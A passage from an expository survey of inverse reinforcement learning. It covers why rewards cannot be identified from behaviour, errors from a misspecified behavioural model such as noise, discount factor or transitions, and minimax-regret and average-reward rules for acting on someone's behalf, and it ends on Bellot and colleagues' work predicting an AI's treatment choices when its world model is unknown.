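Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang that combines the two approaches to study people who read fiction in instalments. It uses Fu and colleagues' algorithm, with the text of each chapter as part of the state, and the economists' normalisation, with a payoff of zero for a reader who quits. Its forecasts for new pricing schemes show that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping chapters and giving away the weaker ones. Rawat and Rust consider the normalisation credible. But like a constant scrap value, it assumes that the payoff from stopping is always the same, and a reader who quits at a cliffhanger may well feel worse than one who quits after a dull chapter.

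Experiments offer a more direct check. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin's 2006 study, in which a model fitted only to a control group accurately predicted how a treated group would change its behaviour. This kind of success is good evidence for the model as a whole, but it supports the normalisation only if the treatment's predicted effect depends on the normalisation. For our firm, an experiment with a grant of 1 would have the same result whether the scrap value was 0 or 5, while the result of one with a 20 per cent refund would depend on which value was correct.

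## Agents that do not choose as the model assumes

An experiment with a 20 per cent refund could show which scrap value is correct, but only if firms follow the softmax rule that the analyst uses to interpret the result. All the forecasts so far rely on a behavioural model of this kind. People forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs, and their mistakes often follow a pattern that random noise can't explain. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's reward from its behaviour without assuming anything about how rational the agent is.

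### Planners and rewards

They describe an agent as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and $p$ is its planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's good sense and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. They add a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

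Some of the compatible pairs are very easy to construct. One is a fixed habit of following $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is an agent that gets a reward only for doing what $\pi$ would do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. We can also reverse any pair. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with a reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R).$$

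Behaviour that fits someone who wants to be healthy and mostly succeeds also fits someone who wants to be ill and mostly fails.

### Does a simple explanation pick out the right pair?

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference won't lead an observer to the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and biases. They measure a pair's complexity $K$ by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

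Take the simplest compatible pair $(p,R)$. A program can apply $p$ to $R$ to get $\pi$, then turn $\pi$ into a habit with zero reward by adding a few lines. If $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns $\pi$ and $c$ is the length of the extra lines, then

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c.$$

The habit is therefore among the simplest explanations. A similar argument shows that the complexity of $(-p,-R)$ is within $c$ of the complexity of $(p,R)$. Both results assume what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable language, meaning a programming language that can express these operations briefly. They acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the habit either.

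Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the habit. They support this with three observations. First, a full account of someone's biases must record how strong they are in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds. Third, after centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases.

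The conjecture is the weakest step. Human behaviour is complex too, and the intended pair has to be compared with the shortest program that generates that behaviour. If people act by working out, imperfectly, how to get what they want, that program may well contain their goals and biases. The intended pair would then be the simplest, and the habit would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the intended pair also determines how far each choice falls short of the best one, and they argue that the policy does not contain this information. But a short program might compute the shortfalls from the policy. Nobody has found such a program or shown that none exists.

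The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could explain everything that has ever happened with a law stating that exactly those events had to happen. Physicists ignore such a law because it doesn't help them predict what will happen tomorrow. Explaining an agent's behaviour as habit has the same defect if the observer has seen only part of that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this difficulty by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict the agent perfectly. They then ask what the person wants.

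These replies don't help against the reversed pair. Suppose the double negative adds three bits to the program, and each extra bit halves the weight we give an explanation. Simplicity then favours the intended pair over its opposite by only eight to one, which is weak grounds for acting on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that people promote their own interests more often than they damage them.

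### What a forecaster needs to know

They define a planner for a single environment. Forecasting also requires knowing what the planner would do in other environments, so we write $p(R,e)$ for the policy it returns in environment $e$. Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, because $(-p)(-R,e)=p(R,e)$ for every $e$. An agent that maximises $R$ therefore makes the same choices as one that minimises $-R$ in every environment, including those the observer has never seen. A forecaster can predict those choices without being able to tell the two agents apart.

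A habit is different. Consider again the agent that picks L when L leads to A, before we swap the destinations.

| Planner | Reward | Before the swap | After the swap | Where the agent is better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 1 for each step in A | L | R | A |
| Minimises reward | −1 for each step in A | L | R | B |
| Always takes L | 0 everywhere | L | L | No difference |
| Always takes L | 1 for each step in A | L | L | A |

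The maximiser and the minimiser always make the same choice, although being in A is good for one and bad for the other. The maximiser and the agent in the last row have the same reward, so the same place is good for both, but they choose differently after the swap. Knowing an agent's reward is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting its choice.

If we watch the agent after the swap and see it take R, we can rule out both habits, but no further observation will rule out the minimiser. In general, an observer can distinguish two pairs by watching the agent in an environment where they predict different choices. If there is no such environment, the difference between the pairs can't affect any forecast. But the environment that would distinguish two pairs may be the one where a forecaster needs to predict the agent's choice.

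In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss people whose behaviour someone else has manipulated. Suppose a person buys a product after seeing an advertisement. They may be acting rationally on a new desire, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement while their desires stayed the same. Both accounts can predict exactly what the person buys with and without the advertisement. A shop can therefore plan its stock without knowing which account is right, but a regulator needs to know in order to decide whether the advertisement harms people.

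Opposite rewards don't always lead to the same forecasts. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his may be even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging from his manner that he has the better hand. If she knew that Bob had the better hand, she would fold in the first case and call in the second. The two accounts differ in how Alice forms her beliefs as well as in what she wants, so they aren't exact reversals of each other.

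Simplicity is also more useful for forecasting than for judging what is good for someone. Suppose we watch an agent in 20 rooms. In each room, a coin toss decides whether L or R leads to A, and the agent goes to A every time. Explaining this as a set of habits of taking L or R requires a list of 20 actions, which takes 20 bits. A description of an agent that goes to A is the same length however many rooms there are. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, the list gets about a millionth of the weight of that description, and it doesn't predict what the agent will do in the next room. A habit of going to A, with no reward, is as simple as wanting to be in A, but both predict the same choice.

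We still have to assume something about the planner. A planner could send the agent to A in the first 20 rooms and to B in the next, so if we allow every possible planner, the predicted choice set is always the whole menu.

### Which mistakes in the model matter

Most observers settle on one behavioural model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate study when that is safe. Let $g(R)$ be how an agent with reward $R$ really behaves, and $f(R)$ how the observer's model predicts it would behave. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees $g(R^*)$ and infers some $\hat R$ that satisfies

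$$f(\hat R)=g(R^*).$$

The model is robust to this error if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Depending on the observer's purpose, "equivalent" can mean that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same optimal policies. The definition also requires that the model can explain anything the agent might do, and that the inferred reward would be equivalent to $R^*$ if the model were correct. Exact maximisation fails the first requirement for consumers whose purchases violate GARP. A second version of the definition limits the distance between the two rewards instead of requiring equivalence.

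Skalse and Abate prove that a model that meets the last requirement tolerates an error exactly when, under that error, an agent with any reward $R$ behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to $R$. Assuming the wrong amount of noise is one such error. Suppose an agent with $\sigma=1$ picks option L over option R 73 per cent of the time because L is worth 1 more. An observer who assumes $\sigma=2$ will infer that L is worth 2 more. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change how they rank policies, and because the assumed noise has doubled too, the observer's forecasts are correct in every environment.

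The error does matter if someone adds a payment of known size. With a payment of 1 for choosing R, the agent will pick L half the time, but the observer will predict 62 per cent. For the same reason, the estimates for subsidies to Colombian exporters depended on the assumed amount of noise.

Skalse and Abate's theorems imply that this is the only kind of error the softmax model is robust to if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to give the right optimal policies, and $Q$ is the unsmoothed value, the model also works for any agent that tries every action occasionally and takes its best action most often, choosing equally good actions equally often. But these guarantees cover only the environment in which the observer watched the agent.

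Skalse and Abate find that mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The earlier example of the refundable deposit that a firm pays on entering a market shows how this happens with the discount factor. The deposit has zero net value to the firm only if the interest on it matches the firm's own discount factor. An observer who has the factor slightly wrong will treat some deposits as having zero net value when they don't, and since these deposits can be any size, the error in the inferred reward has no limit.

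An error in the transition probabilities can even reverse the inferred preference. Suppose L leads to A 51 per cent of the time and R leads to A 50 per cent of the time, and both otherwise lead to B. The agent values A at 100 more than B, so L is worth 1 more than R, and with $\sigma=1$ the agent picks L 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that reward depends only on the place, but who thinks L leads to A only 49 per cent of the time, will infer that the agent values B at 100 more than A. On Skalse and Abate's scale from 0 to 1, the inferred reward is at the maximum distance from the true one.

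The observer won't notice anything wrong in the original environment, because the mistaken model still predicts 73 per cent there. Now suppose that L always leads to A and R always leads to B, and that everyone knows this. The observer will predict that the agent almost always takes R, but the agent will almost always take L.

### Changing one's mind as a reward draws near

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, where a reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $\gamma^t$. Skalse and Abate (2025) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a large body of behavioural research suggests hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Its weight, $1/(1+kt)$, falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

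Suppose someone with $k=1$ can have 10 units of reward on one day or 15 the day after. Five days ahead, the 10 is worth $10/6\approx1.67$ and the 15 is worth $15/7\approx2.14$, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the first day comes, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 only 7.5, so if they can still choose, they take the 10.

An observer who sees the early choice and assumes exponential discounting will infer that $15\gamma^6>10\gamma^5$, or $\gamma>2/3$. On the day itself, the person would wait if $15\gamma>10$, which is the same condition. Every discount factor that fits the early choice therefore implies that the person will wait, but the person does not. If the observer sees both choices, no discount factor fits. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which the passing of time never reverses a preference.

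People may or may not anticipate that they will change their minds. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits at the step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth nothing. With $k=1$, the whole plan is worth

$$-1-\tfrac{16}{2}+\tfrac{30}{3}=1$$

at the start. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+\frac{30}{2}=-1$, so going home is better. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and goes home without buying.

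Suppose an observer who assumes exponential discounting and no ties sees the naïve agent buy a membership and go home. An exponential discounter's choices don't change when it loses an option it wasn't going to use. So whatever rewards and discount factor the observer infers, it will predict that the agent would still buy a membership if the exercise room were closed. In effect, the observer has inferred that the agent values the membership itself. But the naïve agent bought the membership only because it expected to exercise, so if the exercise room were closed, it would go straight home.

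The forecast for the sophisticated agent can also fail. Suppose the gym stops letting members leave until they have exercised. An exponential discounter never gains from losing an option, so an observer who models the agent as one and has seen it refuse a membership will predict another refusal. But the sophisticated agent now buys a membership, because it knows the rule will make it exercise. In both examples the predicted choice set contains only the wrong action. The compatible rewards all agree on that action because the observer has combined each of them with the same mistaken planner.

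Skalse and Abate prove their theorems for an observer who knows exactly how the agent discounts, and leave the case of an observer who assumes the wrong discount function to future work. They consider environments that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps. If the agent's actions have any influence on where it goes, then for any reward there is another that produces the same noisy behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential factor equals the weight the agent gives to a reward one step away.

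For example, suppose an agent with $k=1$ can choose R, which is worth 1.2 immediately, or L. In the first case, L brings nothing now and 2 at the next step. In the second, it brings 1 now and nothing later. The agent gives a reward one step away a weight of ½, so L is worth 1 in both cases and the agent usually picks R. With an exponential discount factor of 0.9, L would be worth 1.8 in the first case, which is better than R, and 1 in the second, which is worse. With a factor of ½, R would be better in both cases.

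This ambiguity is a problem for an adviser who wants to know what the person would choose if they were more patient, but a forecaster who keeps the person's actual discounting can still predict what the person will do in the same environment.

An observer who doesn't know how an agent discounts can treat both the planner and the utility function as unknown, and collect the predictions of every pair that fits the agent's behaviour. Someone who bought a gym membership and then went home without exercising may be an exponential discounter who likes owning the card, or a naïve hyperbolic discounter who meant to exercise. If the exercise room were closed, the observer couldn't rule out either that this person would buy a membership or that they would go home without buying one. But if the observer also knows that the card is worth less than it costs to anyone who doesn't exercise, the person can't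 be an exponential discounter, and the observer can predict that they would go home without buying.

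## Choosing one action on behalf of an agent whose utility is uncertain

An observer who can't tell whether someone would buy a gym membership or go home can report both possibilities, but an assistant that does this person's shopping has to either buy it or not. Acting for someone therefore requires a rule that picks one action even when the predicted choice set contains several.

### Ordering dinner for someone else

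Suppose an assistant has to order dinner for someone it can't reach. The person's past orders fit a curry lover's utility, a sushi lover's utility, and averages of the two. The assistant thinks the curry lover's utility is twice as likely as the sushi lover's.

The regret of an action under a given utility is how much worse it is than the best action under that same utility:

$$\text{regret}(a,u)=\max_{b\in A(m)}u_m(b)-u_m(a).$$

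| Dinner | Utility, curry lover | Utility, sushi lover | Regret, curry lover | Regret, sushi lover | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Sushi | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Omelette | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5.7 |

Most algorithms for learning rewards pick any compatible utility and act as if it were the true one. Here that means ordering curry or sushi, depending on which utility the algorithm picks. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call this a best-case rule, because it works well only if the guess is right. The rule can return exactly those actions that are optimal, and so have zero regret, under some compatible utility. These actions make up the predicted choice set, and the rule has no basis for choosing among them. Lazzati and Metelli add that these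 algorithms don't estimate how much utility the choice could lose, so a user can't tell whether it is safe to act on.

Minimax regret, a worst-case rule, picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, which is the omelette. An average-case rule weights the utilities by their probabilities and picks the action with the smallest average regret, which is the curry.

The person would never order the omelette themselves, because it isn't the best dish under either utility or any average of them. A forecaster can therefore rule it out, but it is the assistant's safest order without randomising. If the assistant can toss a coin between curry and sushi, that is safer still, because the largest expected regret is then only 6. An assistant willing to randomise never needs an action like the omelette, because some lottery over the other actions always beats it.

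Maximin, another cautious rule, picks the action with the highest worst-case utility. In the table it also picks the omelette. But if we subtract 20 from all the sushi lover's utilities, which changes none of their choices, maximin switches to sushi. Regret compares actions only under the same utility, so the subtraction doesn't affect it.

Regret does depend on scale. If we multiply the sushi lover's utilities by three, their choices again stay the same, but both minimax regret and average regret now favour sushi. The assistant therefore has to decide how to compare a curry lover's disappointment with a sushi lover's, which it can't learn from the choices of exact maximisers.

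The same problem can make the worst-case rule useless. In the swapped-destinations example, we can give the agent a reward of $k$ either for each step in A or for the act L. After the swap, taking L has a regret of $9k$ under the reward for A, and taking R has a regret of $k$ under the reward for L. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, every policy has unlimited regret in the worst case. Knowing how noisy the agent's choices are doesn't help, because the advantage of being in A can still take any value. Lazzati and Metelli therefore consider only rewards between −1 and 1 when they apply the worst-case rule, and acknowledge that it isn't clear what bias this limit introduces.

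### What the worst case says about the data

Helpers sometimes have to produce something other than an action, such as an estimate of how much better one policy is than another. Lazzati and Metelli's paper on robustness handles such tasks by defining a loss $\mathcal L(r,x)$ for giving the answer $x$ when the true reward is $r$. Their rule picks the answer whose largest loss over the compatible rewards is smallest. If the difference between two policies ranges from 2 to 8 across those rewards, the best answer is 5, which is wrong by at most 3.

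They call this remaining worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It is zero if the same answer is best under every reward compatible with the data, and it may be large for another task with the same data. If it is too large, the helper has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

This improves on the approach of Skalse and colleagues, who asked only whether the data are sufficient for a purpose. Data can fail that test even when a mistake would lose the agent almost no utility, as for a holidaymaker whose $t$ is known to be close to 0.5.

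If the helper outputs a reward to plan with, the safest one may lie outside the compatible set. Lazzati and Metelli find this counterintuitive, since research on reward learning has focused on finding a reward inside the set. In the dinner example, an assistant that can't toss a coin has the smallest worst-case regret if it plans with a utility that ranks the omelette first, although no compatible utility does.

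### A treatment with an uncertain effect

Governments face the same problem when they can only put bounds on a programme's effect. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, study a planner who has to decide whether to introduce one. If the average effect lies between $b_L$ and $b_U$, the largest regrets are

$$\text{without the programme: }\max(b_U,0),\qquad \text{with it: }\max(-b_L,0).$$

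If the effect is between −2 and 5, the planner could lose up to 5 by rejecting the programme and up to 2 by introducing it, so the minimax-regret choice is to introduce it.

Christensen and colleagues point out that if a planner averages over a prior instead, the decision can depend on that prior even with unlimited data, because data never update the prior on the part of the problem they can't identify. In the dinner example, both utilities explain every past order, so no number of similar orders will change the weight of two thirds that the assistant gave to the curry lover. With a weight of one half, it would order sushi.

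Data can still make the bounds more precise. Christensen and colleagues average each option's largest regret over the statistical uncertainty in the bounds, then choose the option with the smaller average. Treating the estimated bounds as exact can lead to a different choice. Suppose the lower bound is −1 and the upper bound is equally likely to be −0.8 or 2.4. The average upper bound is 0.8, and a planner who treats it as exact rejects the programme, because the largest regret is 0.8 without it and 1 with it. But the largest regret from rejecting it is 0 if the upper bound is −0.8 and 2.4 if it is 2.4, an average of 1.2. The largest regret from introducing it is 1 in both cases, so the planner should introduce it.

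They apply the method to 14 randomised trials of job training, asking whether to offer a programme to young men and young women in Germany. The method's recommendation differs from the shortcut's for some groups. They also apply it to a seller who must set a price with only revealed-preference bounds on demand, like those for the British households.

### Questions that lower the regret

If the assistant can reach the person after all, it should ask a question whose answer will improve the order. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses minimax regret to choose both the policy and the next question. Boutilier and others had already used it this way for one-off decisions. Leonard Savage first suggested the criterion, though he didn't endorse it.

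Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each state and action. In each question, they ask whether one of these rewards is at least $b$, the midpoint of its limits, so either answer halves the range. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but the question can be posed as a standard gamble, which only requires choosing between two options.

Suppose a travel agent is choosing between three hotels for a client. The client's utility for hotel A is between 15 and 19, for B between 14 and 17, and for C between 0 and 12. Hotel A has the smallest maximum regret, which is 2, because A might be worth only 15 and B as much as 17. C's utility is the most uncertain, but asking the client about it would waste time because C can't be the best hotel.

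Regan and Boutilier's preferred method, the current-solution strategy, bases each question on only two policies, the one that minimises the largest regret and the rival that beats it by most in the worst case. The agent multiplies the range of each reward by how often either policy would collect it, then asks about the reward with the largest result. Here the two policies are choosing A and choosing B. A has the wider range, so the agent asks whether A is worth at least 17. If it is, the agent can book A with no possible regret, without knowing any of the three utilities exactly. If it isn't, A still has the smallest maximum regret, but B now has the wider range, so the next question is about B.

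Finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is harder when decisions follow one another. Regan and Boutilier treat it as a game between a planner and an adversary. The planner finds the best policy against a short list of possible rewards, each paired with a rival policy. The adversary then looks for the reward and rival policy that would cause the planner the most regret, and adds them to the list. The game ends when the adversary can't find a pair that would cause more regret than those already listed. The adversary's search is slow, so the exact method suits only small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent.

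They tested the questions on 20 random environments, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered truthfully. The current-solution strategy found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average, and reduced the largest possible regret to zero in fewer than 100. At the end, the total width of the reward ranges was still 67.8 per cent of its original value. A strategy that always asked about the widest range cut the total to 15.6 per cent, but reduced the regret more slowly.

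In a second test, with 900 combinations of state and action, a system had to share computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The questions covered only 12 per cent of the combinations, compared with 68 per cent when maximin policies guided them. Except at the very start, the regret-based method even achieved a higher worst-case value than the maximin method, because its questions were more informative.

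Regan and Boutilier's questions leave most of the rewards uncertain, so the helper may have to start asking again if the environment changes. Their method also assumes that users answer reliably, and they leave handling users' mistakes to future work.

### Why an average reward is enough

The average-case rule is much easier to compute. To see why, write $w(r)$ for the weight on each compatible reward, and let $V_\pi(r)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in the new environment if the reward is $r$. The helper wants the policy that minimises

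$$\int w(r)\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_{\pi'}(r)-V_\pi(r)\Big]dr.$$

The first term in the brackets is the same whichever policy the helper picks, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising the average of $V_\pi(r)$. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, allowing for discounting. The average of such a sum is the sum with each reward replaced by its average, so

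$$\int w(r)\,V_\pi(r)\,dr=V_\pi(\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\int w(r)\,r\,dr.$$

The helper can therefore compute one average reward $\bar r$, called the centroid, and plan with it as if it were the true reward. (Weights that don't add up to 1 only change its scale.) In the dinner example, the average utilities are 6.7 for curry, 4 for sushi and 5 for the omelette, so the assistant still orders curry. The result also holds if the new environment forbids some policies, for instance because they cost too much.

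### Weights that favour some policies

A natural prior gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, which with many rewards is a uniform prior on a cube. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour.

In their example, an agent in room 1 can stay there or move permanently to room 2, where it has two actions. Staying in room 1 has a reward of $x$ per step, and the two actions in room 2 have rewards of $y$ and $z$. If the agent is very patient, the reward for the move itself hardly matters, so the agent ends up in the room with the highest of the three rewards. One of the four possible policies is to stay in room 1 but take the action worth $y$ if in room 2. The agent follows this policy only if $x>y>z$, which is one of six equally likely orders. The cube therefore gives the policy a weight of a sixth,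 whereas a prior that treated all four policies equally would give it a quarter. The cube gives a third to each of the two policies that leave room 1, because room 2 offers two chances of a high reward.

The cube might be right that the agent is more likely to prefer the room with more options, since this is true of an agent with random tastes. The cube's bias towards particular policies also depends on the environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for an agent that always acts optimally, the cube favours no deterministic policy over another when averaged over random transition probabilities.

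But they want a prior that treats policies alike in the environment where the observer watched the agent. They use the fact that any reward under which a policy is optimal has the form

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-G(s,a),$$

where $G(s,a)$ is how much the agent loses by taking $a$ instead of its best action. Instead of limiting the rewards directly, they limit these two components. Each $V(s)$ lies between $-C_1\kappa_\pi$ and $C_1\kappa_\pi$, and $G(s,a)$ lies between 0 and $C_2$ for every action other than the best one. The factor

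$$\kappa_\pi=|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|^{-1/n}$$

corrects for the fact that the same range of values covers a larger volume of rewards under some policies than others. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, every deterministic policy then gets the same volume, $2^nC_1^nC_2^{n(k-1)}$.

The average reward now has a very simple form. The values $V(s)$ are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average to zero. The demonstrated action has no loss, and each alternative has an average loss of $C_2/2$. After adjusting the scale and origin, the demonstrated action gets 1 and the others get 0. In a state the agent never visited, each of the $k$ actions is equally likely to be its best, so each gets $1/k$. The same approach works for two kinds of noisy choice, if the agent visits every state:

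| Assumed behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The agent always takes a best action | 1 for the action it took, 0 for the others, $1/k$ in unvisited states |
| Softmax choice, allowing for future noise | $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Softmax choice based on the unsmoothed $Q$ | $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)$ |

To calculate these rewards, the observer needs only a record of what the agent did, and doesn't have to know the old transition probabilities. If the agent always acts optimally, the number of recorded runs $N$ that guarantees exactly the right average reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

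$$N\ge\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\log\frac{m}{\delta},$$

where $m$ is the number of states the agent visits and $p_{\min}$ is the chance that a single run includes the one it visits least often. (Each run must have at least as many steps as there are states.) With 20 states, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, 60 runs are enough. Softmax choice requires far more data, because the observer has to estimate how often the agent takes each action. With four actions, the rarest of which has a probability of 0.05, the corresponding guarantee of getting every log-probability within 0.1 requires about 25 million runs. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a typical problem may need far fewer.

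### Reversed controls

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a grid of 100 squares. An agent can move in four directions or stay still, and the observer sees it move right for a few steps and then stop. In the new environment the controls are reversed, so pressing "right" moves the agent left. In some tests, certain squares are also off limits.

The method produces policies aimed at repeating the agent's old actions in the squares where it took them, even though those actions now have the opposite effect. They resemble policies designed to match, as closely as possible, how often the agent took each action in each square. The main difference is that the average reward treats all visited squares as equally important. These simulations show how the method behaves, but they don't test whether the agent would want the result.

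Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the average reward leads to the agent's old policy, whatever the new transition probabilities, if the agent visited every state and the new environment adds no restrictions. This holds for exact maximisation and for softmax choice based on the unsmoothed $Q$, where the best new policy takes the agent's most frequent action in each state. A machine that plans with the plain log-probability reward will also seek out places where the agent was more predictable, because an action that the agent took 90 per cent of the time gets −0.1, while one it took half the time gets −0.7.

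The log-probability reward is also the compatible reward with $V=0$ everywhere. Fu and colleagues had already found that this reward could fail in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, but argue that Fu and colleagues needed extra assumptions to do better, while their own method is for a helper who has no grounds for such assumptions.

But treating policies alike doesn't determine the average reward. Suppose we move the range of $V(A)$ up by 10 for every policy and leave the other ranges unchanged. Every policy still has the same volume of rewards, but the average reward now includes a potential of 10 at A, and the helper may choose differently after the transitions change. Centring the values on zero is a separate decision to treat places as equally good on average. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that a prior that treats policies alike in the old environment may favour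 some of them in the new one.

### What the average conceals

In the swapped-destinations example, suppose the agent first takes L to A, makes one more move there, and the run ends. Each state has two actions, and there is no discounting. The observer has seen the agent move in A but never in B. After the swap, L leads to B, so the method gives L 1 for the familiar action and ½ for an unfamiliar move in B, a total of 1.5. R now leads to A, so it gets 0 for the unfamiliar action and 1 for repeating the old move in A, a total of 1. The method therefore repeats L. That is the right choice if the agent took L because it liked L, but if it wanted to be in A, the helper should have taken R.

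The scores of 1.5 and 1 don't measure how much the compatible rewards differ over which action is best. If $C_1=C_2$, about 61 per cent of the prior's weight on compatible rewards is on those under which the agent itself would take L, and about 39 per cent is on those under which it would take R. A larger $C_1$ brings the split closer to even without changing the average reward, so the recommendation can be the same even when the prior is almost equally divided between L and R.

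Now suppose the agent makes three moves in A or B, each in a new state with two actions. L scores $1+\frac32=2.5$ and R scores 3, so the helper switches to R. The forecast doesn't change, because the prior still gives a 61 per cent chance that the agent would take L. The helper prefers A because it knows what to do there and would have to guess in B. The agent knows its own preferences and wouldn't have to guess, so the helper's choice doesn't predict the agent's.

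Lazzati and Metelli describe their prior as a mathematical tool for a helper who has only the demonstrations and must act, not as a claim about where real agents' rewards come from. They consider picking an arbitrary reward too optimistic, and the worst-case rule hard to compute and potentially too conservative. They also prove that, if the behavioural model is correct, planning with their average reward is optimal in the original environment. Repeating old actions can also be a sensible default, as it was in Villin and colleagues' simulations.

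The case for using the average is weaker when the helper can ask a question or refuse to act. In the dinner example, ordering curry has an average regret of 4, so finding out which dish the person prefers is worth 4 on average. A helper that has kept only the average utilities of 6.7, 4 and 5 can't work this out, because it would have the same three numbers if it were certain that those were the person's utilities.

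## AI systems whose goal is known and whose beliefs are not

People may train an AI system to maximise something they can measure, such as the share of patients who recover, and still not know what it will do in a new hospital. Its decisions there also depend on what it expects each treatment to achieve. Bellot and colleagues work out which decisions such a system might take in a new environment and which an observer can rule out.

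The work described here assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and that the observer can record the utility of every outcome. The compatible set therefore contains world models instead of utility functions. Ann and Ben made the same umbrella choices with different beliefs and different utilities, but here only the beliefs can vary.

### Two treatments and a second drug

The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call tablets and injections. The utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The records also show whether each patient's blood pressure was in the higher or lower of two ranges.

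| Patients in training | Given tablets | Given injections |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range, recovered | 20% | 40% |
| Higher range, did not recover | 20% | 0% |
| Lower range, recovered | 20% | 20% |
| Lower range, did not recover | 40% | 40% |

Injections cure 60 per cent of patients and tablets 40 per cent, so in training the AI gives injections. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in the higher range. We want to know whether the AI will still give injections.

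Among patients whose blood pressure was already in the higher range, injections cured everyone and tablets cured half. But these patients may differ from the others in ways the records don't show, such as fitness or attitude to their health. Raising someone's blood pressure with a drug doesn't give them the same fitness.

A structural causal model makes this distinction precise. It has a function for each variable, which computes the variable's value from other variables and hidden factors, and a probability distribution over the hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Here the second drug replaces whatever used to determine a patient's blood pressure, $Z$, with the constant "higher". This is written $do(z)$, where $z$ is the new value.

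Bellot and colleagues describe the AI's world model as a structural causal model too. They don't claim that the AI contains such equations, only that it behaves as if it used them. They also assume *grounding*, which means that the world model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each decision in the training environment. If $\hat P_d$ is what the AI expects after decision $d$, and $P_d$ is what actually happens, then

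$$\hat P_d(V)=P_d(V)\quad\text{for every decision } d,$$

where $V$ stands for all the recorded variables. This is an assumption about competence, and it may be reasonable for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment.

A grounded AI must agree with every number in the table. But no patient in the records had their blood pressure raised, so the AI can believe many different things about what would happen to those in the lower range. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that agree on the training data and disagree about the second drug:

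| Situation | Recover with tablets | Recover with injections | The AI gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, both models | 40% | 60% | Injections |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | Injections |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | Tablets |

In the second model, if a patient's blood pressure is in the lower range, raising it guarantees that tablets will work and injections won't. A doctor might find that hard to believe, but the training data can't rule out that the AI believes it.

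### When an observer can rule out a treatment

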